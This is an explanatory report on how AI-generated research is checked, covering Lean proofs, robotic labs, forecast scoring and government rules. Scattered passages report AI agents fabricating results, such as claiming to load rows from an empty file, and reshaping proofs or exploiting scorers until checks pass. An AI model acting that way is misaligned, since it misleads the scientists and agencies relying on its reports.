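Baumann and colleagues also report that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews. The average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This is weak evidence, because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI reviews, and an average of several scores is more stable than a single score.

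The evidence best supports the second position. AI reviews still miss between a third and a half of the weaknesses that people raise, which is too many to justify removing most human reviewers, though a journal could reasonably test whether two AI-assisted reviewers can do the work of three. The argument that human reviewers add independence holds only if they judge papers themselves, and some already leave that to AI. ICML 2026 used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who used language models after promising not to, and flagged about 1% of all reviews.

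Responsibility is a more durable reason to leave the final decision with people. Mo argues that when one AI system verifies another, the verifier must also be trusted, so eventually a person has to judge. As elmerdata puts it, people remain necessary because institutions can hold them responsible, not because they calculate better or make fewer mistakes.

### Understanding as a reason for human review

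Independence and responsibility both matter because results can be wrong. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave a reason for human involvement that would apply even if AI systems never made mistakes. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published their declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). It appeared a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

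The declaration accepts that language models can now solve major open problems. It objects to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians solve them to gain understanding, and a solution is an imperfect measure of that understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the argument in detail. Solving a famous problem has usually meant that someone found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify the idea until students can learn it, which can take decades. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also say that some companies have rushed to announce solutions without properly writing them up, drawing out the new methods or crediting earlier work.

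More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the objections "will not age well". He argues that the idea of understanding has changed before, as mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. He writes that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it does with some human work.

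Even on Nguyen's view, people still have to interpret the result. A reviewer can help by asking what the new idea is, where else it might apply and whose work it builds on. How much this matters depends on what the result is for. An engineer may need only reliable confirmation that a formula holds, while someone who wants to teach the result or extend it to a new case needs to know why it holds.

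## Testing the result against proof, experiment or observation

An engineer who needs to know only that a formula holds can get better evidence than a reviewer's approval. A computer can check every step of a proof, a laboratory can try to make a predicted material, and a weather station can record whether it rained. How persuasive the paper is does not affect these tests. People still have to interpret the results, and most disputes are about that interpretation.

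### Ranking the checks

Ding and colleagues sort checks into eight levels by whether passing the check means the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. The table gives an example of each level, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | Kind of check | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof checker | Lean accepts the proof of a theorem | The formal statement may not say what the author meant |
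| 2 | Test that a program can run | A proposed equation predicts data the agent never saw | A wrong mechanism can give the right numbers |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | A robot makes a thin film and an instrument measures its conductivity | The agent's explanation of the result |
| 4 | Comparison with a source | A cited passage supports the sentence | The source, or the conclusion drawn from it |
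| 5 | Learned scoring model | A trained verifier approves an informal proof | The agent may have learned to exploit the scorer |
| 6 | Expert judgment | An astronomer accepts an agent's reading of a spectrum | The expert may simply follow the agent's framing |
| 7 | Weak signals between agents | Several agents agree after a debate | They may share a mistake |
| 8 | The model's own opinion | An AI scientist scores its own paper | The model may favour its own style |

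The top and bottom of this ranking are convincing, but the middle is debatable. Comparison with a source ranks above expert judgment because it is closer to automatic and harder to fool. But an expert may notice a missing control group, which no citation check would reveal. Similarly, for a claim about a material, measuring the material is usually better evidence than a good fit to stored data. The ranking is most useful for judging how easily an agent could pass a check with a wrong result.

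One project can also contain claims at several levels. When an agent schedules telescope observations, the follow-up observations show whether it chose well, but they don't test its interpretation of the resulting spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that a well-checked claim can lend credibility to an unchecked one, so each claim needs its own grade.

Few research agents have reached the upper levels with a scientific claim. Of the 24 systems in the survey, nine ran a complete research loop, and seven of those relied on a mechanical check such as rerunning a program. Only one, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, used physical experiments to validate its loop from outside, and it predates agents built on language models.

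### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a program called the kernel checks each step.

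Suppose a proof uses the theorem that every multiple of 4 is even to conclude that some number *n* is even. The kernel checks that the proof has already established that *n* is a multiple of 4, and that the theorem's conclusion matches the claim that *n* is even. It continues until every step rests on an axiom or an earlier checked theorem. An author can't skip a step without marking the gap, which Lean allows with the keyword `sorry`. Anyone relying on a proof should therefore confirm that no `sorry` remains and that the author hasn't added convenient axioms.

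An AI verifier for informal proofs estimates whether an argument works, whereas a proof assistant's kernel checks formal proofs by applying fixed rules. Formal proof gives more certainty, but until recently it took too much work for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code.

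### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can't check whether a statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

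A formal statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is easier to overlook than a false one, because a false statement can't be proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and according to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader could wrongly assume that it did.

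The written proof can also differ from the one Lean checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI system translating an argument can change it until Lean accepts the result. The formal theorem still holds, but Lean has not checked the written argument, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse the method. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, though a specialist can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

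The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

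*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional proof checkers and that one command runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these checkers under close human supervision and proved that the checker's method is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the checker and the kernel are not fully independent, but a false proof would now have to get past several different programs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead and recommends its strictest checking procedure for them.

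### Checking a 15,000-page proof

Formal checking can also expose errors that human readers have missed for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

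The agents could not simply copy the published arguments, because some did not work. Most of the problems were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the key results in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's proof uses a different argument.

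Someone still has to confirm that the final statement is the classification theorem. To understand it, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. The guide on Xena said in November 2026 that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. It described the proof itself as by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

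That evidence helps guard against definitions that are too narrow. If a definition had left out a simple group, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and Lean would have rejected the proof. But if a definition were too broad and let in groups that don't belong, the list could still cover every simple group and the proof could still pass. People checking the definitions should therefore look especially for ones that include too much.

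### A mathematical result with practical consequences

A correct theorem can still leave people unsure what to do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography hides a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions, and is designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. One paper described a new attack on some lattices with a regular algebraic structure. The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use structured lattices.

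Lean checked the proofs, according to the news site The Record. The check established that the theorems follow from their definitions, including the bound on how the attack's running time grows. It did not establish whether anyone could use the attack.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), took up that question. Anthropic had shared the results with several of its members two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out some smaller factors, as *n* raised to the power

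*p*(*k*) × log *n*

Here *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components, and *p*(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. If *k* stays fixed, the running time grows slowly for an attack of this kind as *n* increases. With base-2 logarithms and *c* = *p*(*k*), the attack takes 2 to the power 64*c* steps when *n* is 256, and 2 to the power 100*c* when *n* is 1,024. Quadrupling *n* therefore raises the exponent by only 56%, compared with 300% if the exponent were proportional to *n*.

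But the standards increase security by raising *k* while keeping *n* at 256, so the slow growth in *n* gives an attacker no advantage. The formula also does not specify the size of *c*. If *c* were 16, the attack would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. CIRG estimates that even for the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks need far less computation and are still far from practical.

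The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, so this figure is itself partly AI-generated. However, the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude to change the conclusion about the attack in its present form. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Writing separately for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

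NIST, which publishes the standards, wrote in a 3 December assessment that it "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also called for an urgent re-evaluation of the cryptography community's projections, because AI is providing increasingly capable tools for analysis. NIST has an interest in defending its own standards, but outside cryptographers had already reached a similar view.

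| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lean check | Do the theorems follow from the definitions? | Yes |
| CIRG's assessment | Does the attack threaten the standards at the sizes people use? | No, though it will probably improve |
| NIST's assessment | Should organisations still adopt the standards? | Yes, and faster than planned |

These steps could not rule out a better attack. Anthropic also reported finding no improved attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and other theorems in its papers strengthen the case that these lattices are secure. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence. But the value of a failed search depends on how thorough it was, so the panel asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

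A second set of discoveries, disclosed in the same week, can't yet go through these steps in public because it is unpublished. On 2 December, US officials said AI companies had told them of discoveries, separate from the lattice papers, that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but outside cryptographers can't check that assessment either.

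### What A-Lab made

To tell whether an experiment has made a material, someone has to identify the product. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

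A-Lab identified each product by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The lab had no earlier experimental reports of its targets, so the team simulated their patterns from computed structures. Two machine learning models compared these with the measured pattern and predicted which compounds were in the powder. Another program then adjusted a calculated pattern for that mixture until it fitted the measurements, and estimated how much of each compound was present. If the target made up half or less of the product, A-Lab tried another recipe.

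Outside chemists soon questioned these identifications. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that chemists already knew these versions. In a disordered crystal, different metals share positions more or less at random instead of each having its own set. A-Lab's targets came from a database that represents every compound as ordered, so a known disordered material can look like a new ordered one.

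A correction followed in 2026, more than two years after the original paper (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The team re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. They confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Szymanski and colleagues also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

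The 36 confirmed syntheses do not refute the chemists' criticism. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so A-Lab could have made a version of all 36 targets even if many of the products were known disordered materials. The re-analysis supports the claim that A-Lab can make its targets, though many samples still contained prominent by-products. It provides much less support for the original claim that the laboratory discovered new materials.

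More measurements could have narrowed the dispute earlier. Neutron diffraction, for example, can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Ding and colleagues point out more generally that a physical test can reveal only what its instruments can detect. Anyone relying on a robotic laboratory's result should ask which other materials would have produced the same reading.

### Scoring a weather forecast

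Weather agencies can test an AI model every day because they can soon observe the actual weather. They save each forecast before the event, so nobody can adjust it afterwards. Later, they compare it with readings from weather stations, balloons and other instruments. They also compare it with an analysis, a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere that combines measurements with a short model forecast.

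For a quantity such as temperature, a common score is the root mean square error. The agency squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root of that average. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 degrees give a score of about 2.2. The agency calculates the score separately for each region and each number of days ahead, and does the same for the older model over the same dates. If the new model's error after six days equals the old model's error after five, forecasters get an extra day's notice at the same accuracy.

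Average squared error can favour forecasts that are too cautious. Suppose a storm with winds of 30 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, while the other stays calm. A forecast of 30 for one town and 0 for the other is exactly right half the time and wrong by 30 in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 450. A forecast of 15 for both towns is always wrong by 15, so its average squared error is 225. It scores better although it never predicts a storm. Agencies therefore score extremes and storms separately.

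In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began operating an AI version of its global forecast model. NOAA reported that the AI model predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than the traditional model at longer lead times but was worse at predicting their intensity. A single overall score would not have shown this difference, which matters to people preparing for a hurricane.

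Live forecasts also avoid data leakage, a risk when testing on old weather records because AI weather models learn from decades of past data. Even a good live record has limits. As Ding and colleagues point out, an AI weather model can produce a state of the atmosphere that breaks a physical conservation law, and the model's confidence does not indicate when this happens. Past scores are least informative about conditions unlike those in the training data.

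### Cost, delay and what each test covers

| Test | Cost | Delay | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Many AI agents and, for the largest proofs, a very powerful computer | 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, 24 for the classification | Claims that people can state in formal mathematics |
| Robotic experiment | $2 million for A-Lab | 17 days for the original run, over two years for the correction | Materials the laboratory can handle and properties its instruments can measure |
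| Forecast verification | Low, because agencies already collect the measurements | Days for one forecast, months or longer for a reliable average | Quantities that someone measures, with slow progress on rare events |

*Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, in Popular Science, gives the cost of A-Lab and reports that the lab can test up to 200 samples a day. In the 17-day run, it tried 353 recipes, or about 21 a day. Even at that slower rate, a laboratory can make materials much faster than chemists can agree on what those materials are.

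Size can also be an obstacle in mathematics. Anthropic asked the person who wrote the Xena guide to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Their own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most proofs are far smaller, but few people can independently check one this large without similar help.

Rerunning code usually takes fewer resources than any of these tests. But *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that several independent teams can regenerate a result that rests on corrupt observations.

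Many sciences have no easy test of this kind. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial. The only decisive test is to run the trial, which can take years, and the prediction was supposed to help decide whether to run it. Such agents often show which evidence they used, so a reviewer can check that a cited scan shows a shadow on the lung, but the diagnosis can still be wrong even if it does.

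Climate projections for the end of the century can't be checked against the outcome for decades. Economists can rarely run a national tax policy twice under the same conditions, and nobody can rerun the evolution of a species. Researchers in these fields can still test part of a claim. A climate model should reproduce past changes that its makers did not use to tune it, and a theory about a tax should predict something measurable within a year or two. A failed prediction can quickly expose a bad theory, but a successful one supports the long-term claim only to the extent that the same causes will still be at work.

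## Finding the rules that bind a government science agency

Government science agencies work in many of the fields where a decisive test is slow or impossible, and officials may act on a result before anyone has repeated it. The checks an agency must carry out depend on who did the work and what the agency does with the result. In the United States, no single document lists all of these checks.

### What US agencies are doing with AI

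President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that its goal is to make US research and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years. The Department of Energy leads the work through its 17 national laboratories and is building a platform that connects supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and automated laboratories.

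By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and the Genesis Mission had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The applications were for a $293 million funding call, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), so the $5 billion is not the projects' budget. By October there were 297 projects across 369 institutions.

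Some of these projects will be much easier to check than others. One will develop a shared AI platform to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Operators can measure whether the beam improves. Another project, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. Nobody can inspect a billion scenarios, so engineers would have to compare a sample with slower, trusted simulations and with records of how the grid has behaved.

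NASA announced its support for the Genesis Mission on 22 July 2026 (Taveau 2026, *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery*). NIST followed in August with an agreement to work with the Energy Department's Office of Science on biotechnology, quantum science and materials. NIST also described two-year efforts of its own, one on AI agents for manufacturing and one on agents that detect and repair cyberattacks. NIST's announcement does not give it a role in validating the mission's research results, although NIST has built software for checking whether citations support a text.

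In June 2026 Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told Nuwer (2026, *Darío Gil*) that the laboratories were demonstrating AI systems that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and analyse the results in a closed loop. By 3 December the department was deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network, according to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026).

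### What Gil has said about validation

Gil's most specific statement came the day after the launch, in a *Science* article written with the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler. As McKenzie quotes it, scientists must use AI to produce "verifiable results with data, methodologies, code, and outputs available for public scrutiny". These materials would give an outside checker most of a provenance record, though the list omits failed or abandoned runs. The mission also uses proprietary and classified data, which the public can't examine, so people with special access would have to check some of its results.

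His later remarks are more general. "We are science first, and not AI first," he said in a podcast described in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific*. He told Nuwer that deep knowledge of a field gives even the most powerful tools their rigour. He also described AI models that learn from validated simulations and give answers in a fraction of the time. Validating the simulations does not automatically validate such a model, because the model may be wrong about conditions the simulations never covered.

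Lori Diachin, a senior computing official at Livermore, said more bluntly in the same podcast that people can't necessarily trust what an AI model produces and that "the buck has to stop with the human".

Gil and Diachin both leave the final judgment to scientists, but their statements don't specify who must repeat a result, how many errors are acceptable or what happens when a check fails. Those details would have to come from binding rules or each laboratory's own procedures.

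### The order that created the mission

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) contains the full text of Executive Order 14363. It has no requirement to validate, reproduce or peer-review an AI-generated result. Three of its provisions come close:

- The platform must include AI agents to "evaluate experimental outcomes", but the order does not require anyone to check those evaluations.
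- The Secretary of Energy must identify initial data and models for the mission, including "provenance tracking". This could show where a dataset came from, but the order does not extend it to the steps an agent takes with the data.
- The secretary must review robotic laboratories and the technical and operational standards that AI-directed experiments need. The order does not specify what those standards should contain.

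The secretary also reports to the President every year on research outcomes, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The order does not require the report to include error rates or failed replications, and a paper that was later retracted would count as a publication until its retraction.

The order creates no rights that a person could assert in court, so nobody outside the government can enforce it. The legal research group LawAI points out that the order also can't provide new funding or legal authority by itself. Agencies must carry it out in line with existing law, so joining the mission does not exempt them from other rules.

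### The "Gold Standard Science" order

The broadest of those rules is the White House's Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025. It lists nine criteria for agency science, which must, for example, be reproducible, transparent, conducted with scepticism about its findings, and subject to unbiased peer review. The order doesn't mention AI, but it covers scientific information however it is produced or used, so it applies to work done with AI.

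Some of its requirements would help someone check an AI-generated result. When scientific information is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions, the agency must publish the data, analyses and models behind it, including the models' source code where applicable. Employees who use scientific information in agency decisions must document the uncertainties, including how these carry through any model.

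The publication duty has gaps when the model is a commercial AI system. It covers only information in the agency's possession, and an agency that pays to use a company's model usually doesn't have the model's code or weights. The order also protects confidential business information. An agency could still publish its instructions to the model, the outputs and the run logs. The order doesn't list these, though some might count as "analyses".

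The ban on misconduct has a similar gap. The order defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, which describes what several agents did when their data were missing. But the ban applies to employees, and an agent is not one. Employees must not "knowingly rely" on the products of misconduct, and honest error does not count as misconduct. A scientist who unknowingly published an agent's invented data would therefore probably not break this rule, though the agency would still have to correct the information.

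Whether the order applies to the Genesis projects depends on who does the research. Contractors run all but one of the 17 national laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees. The order directs agencies to hold contractors to the same rules "to the extent practicable". Universities lead many of the projects, but the order doesn't name grant recipients among those it binds. It does cover a university's result when an agency uses that result.

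Each agency head appoints a senior official to run the process for investigating violations. The official must be a presidential appointee or a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service, and may consult scientists. Unless a law requires otherwise, this process is the only way to deal with an alleged violation. The White House budget director can waive any requirement for good cause. For national security work, the agency head decides how far the order applies, which matters at a weapons laboratory such as Livermore.

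### The budget office's memo on AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how agencies manage AI. Its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, puts its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

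Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, keep adequate human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees compliance and can grant waivers, which the agency reports to OMB. The memo excludes national security systems.

Most AI used in research will not meet the high-impact definition. An agent that searches for a better solar cell affects nobody's rights, and a wrong answer mainly wastes laboratory time. An agent could qualify if it controls dangerous equipment or if its analysis determines whether a drug is considered safe. Even then, the memo's test is whether the system works acceptably for its purpose, and a system that passes can still produce a false result in a particular study.

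### The 2004 bulletin on peer review

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review*, issued in December 2004, comes closest to a general requirement for an outside check. It requires specialists to review influential scientific information before an agency releases it as its own. The agency must choose reviewers with suitable expertise and no conflicts of interest, and publish their names and report.

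The requirements are stricter for assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. For these, the agency must normally use outside reviewers and publish a written response to their report.

The bulletin predates generative AI and does not mention AI. It applies to information however the agency produced it, so an influential AI-generated result needs review like any other. An AI critic could presumably help the reviewers, but an agency would struggle to present one as a reviewer, because the bulletin's rules on expertise, affiliation and conflicts of interest were written for human reviewers.

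The bulletin's main limit is that it covers only what an agency officially releases. It does not cover a paper that a government scientist publishes with a note that it does not represent the agency's views, or work by a university team with a federal grant. It also exempts some national security information and urgent health and safety information. OMB and the White House science office oversee compliance, and outsiders have no right to sue under the bulletin.

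### An agency's own policy

Agencies can add stricter rules of their own. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) outlines an internal AI programme with four parts, including "AI for Research" and "AI Governance". In June 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, prohibited reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI to analyse the applications or write their critiques.

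NIH bans reviewers from using generative AI on applications because pasting one into a chatbot may disclose someone's unpublished ideas. It enforces the ban through the confidentiality agreement that reviewers sign. The ban does not cover AI that scientists use in their experiments or data analysis, so it does nothing to validate AI-generated results. A policy with "generative AI" in its title may concern only confidentiality or writing, so a reader looking for validation rules should check which activities it covers.

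| US rule | Does it cover AI used in research? | Check it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis order, 2025 | Yes | None for individual results | Secretary of Energy, who reports to the President |
| Gold Standard Science order, 2025 | Yes, without mentioning AI | Release of data and models for influential results, and documented uncertainty in decisions | Senior official chosen by the agency head |
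| OMB memo on AI, 2025 | Rarely, unless the output affects rights or safety | Testing and monitoring of the system | Agency's chief AI officer, with reports to OMB |
| OMB peer-review bulletin, 2004 | Yes, if the agency officially releases an influential result | Review by named specialists | The agency, with oversight by OMB and the White House science office |
| NIH ban, 2023 | No, only AI used to review grant applications | None | NIH, through a confidentiality agreement |

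### How the rules apply to one result

Suppose an AI agent at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the University of California runs for the Energy Department, finds a coating that seems to stop batteries from catching fire. The laboratory's scientists publish the finding in a journal with a note that it does not represent the department's views.

The OMB memo's high-impact rules don't apply, because nobody's safety depends on the output yet. The peer-review bulletin doesn't apply either, because this isn't an official release. The Gold Standard order binds the scientists only to the extent that the department requires its contractor to follow it. At this stage, the main outside check is the journal's review, and reviewers rarely open the code or logs.

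Now suppose the Department of Transportation relies on the finding in a rule about shipping batteries. That makes the finding influential, so the department must document how uncertain it is, ensure that it has had adequate peer review, and publish the data and models in the department's possession. But the agent's logs belong to a laboratory under a different department, which may not have kept them. The strongest duties begin when an agency uses a result, but much of the evidence can be saved only while the result is being produced. A laboratory that expects others to rely on its work should therefore save the full provenance record from the start, even if no rule yet requires it.

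### The health report with studies that did not exist

In May 2025, the day before President Trump signed the Gold Standard order, the White House released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on childhood disease. The report, written by a presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited more than 500 sources. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of them did not exist. The report listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as the author of a paper on adolescent mental health that she had not written.

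*The Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker associated with OpenAI's software. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format sources, though it does not show how much of the text AI wrote. The White House blamed formatting problems, and officials replaced the false references.

Looking up every reference before publication would have exposed the seven invented studies. Even by hand, at two minutes each, one person could have looked up 500 references in about 17 hours. This check would not have caught the report's misdescriptions of real studies, such as its use of a study of college students as evidence about children.

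None of the US rules described above explicitly requires anyone to check references. The peer-review bulletin might have led to a check, but it governs agencies, and it is unclear whether it covers a report from a presidential commission. Reviewers might also have missed the false references, since they usually concentrate on the argument. The Gold Standard order did not yet exist, and even if it had, an official who believed the references were real would probably not have breached its ban on misconduct.

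The Information Quality Act requires agencies to let affected people request corrections to published information. However, in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, so courts are unlikely to overturn an agency's refusal to make a correction.

### Australia's CSIRO and the EU's Joint Research Centre

Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, is not binding on CSIRO, the national science agency. The policy requires "non-corporate" government bodies, which are legally part of the Commonwealth, to name accountable officials and publish a statement on how they use AI. CSIRO is a separate legal body, so the policy only encourages it to comply.

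For the research itself, CSIRO follows the *Australian Code for the Responsible Conduct of Research* (2018). The code does not mention generative AI, but it requires researchers to keep clear, accurate and complete records, which would include an agent's logs. It defines misconduct as a serious breach that is intentional, reckless or negligent. A CSIRO scientist who published an agent's invented data without looking at the input files could therefore be guilty of misconduct through negligence. Under the US order, the same scientist could more easily claim honest error. CSIRO investigates alleged breaches by its own staff.

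The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's in-house science service. The EU's AI Act applies to EU institutions as well as companies, but it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A research agent built only to study materials would be exempt. If the Commission later used the same agent to make decisions about people, the exemption would no longer apply, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would oversee its use.

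European research codes deal with AI more directly than the Australian one. The 2023 edition of the *European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity*, the Commission's reference for research it funds, tells researchers to report their use of AI in a way that helps others verify or replicate the work. It lists hiding the use of AI in drafting a publication as an unacceptable practice. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, researchers remain responsible for their output. Both the European code and CSIRO's leave enforcement mainly to researchers' employers, and neither requires an independent team to repeat an AI-generated result before publication.

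## Deciding who is accountable and who is independent in an agency

The existing rules mostly leave agencies to decide who is accountable when a result is wrong and who may check it. Every available arrangement has a drawback, and on several points nobody has yet shown which works best.

### Who answers for an error

One AI agent received an empty data file and reported loading 2,400 rows. If a government laboratory had published that analysis, the blame could have fallen on the scientist who signed it, the agency that released it or the company that supplied the model.

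Journals hold scientists accountable for work they produce with AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to accept accountability for the work, and it bars AI tools from authorship because they can't do so. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, applies the same reasoning to agents that carry out research independently, arguing that they can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Pennock says the scientists who use these agents must oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and answer questions from other scientists and the public.

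Robert Braun, of the Institute for Advanced Studies (IHS) in Vienna, has proposed a disclosure framework called CRediT-AI, in which authors state where AI shaped each human contribution and people keep the responsibility (IHS, *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*). Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, also holds that delegating a task doesn't remove responsibility for it. A scientist who hands over a data analysis, for example, needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible.

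This approach is weak because a scientist can sign for more than anyone could check. The 936 agents in Maier's experiment produced 1.92 million numbers, and reading each one for one second would take more than 13 working weeks. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

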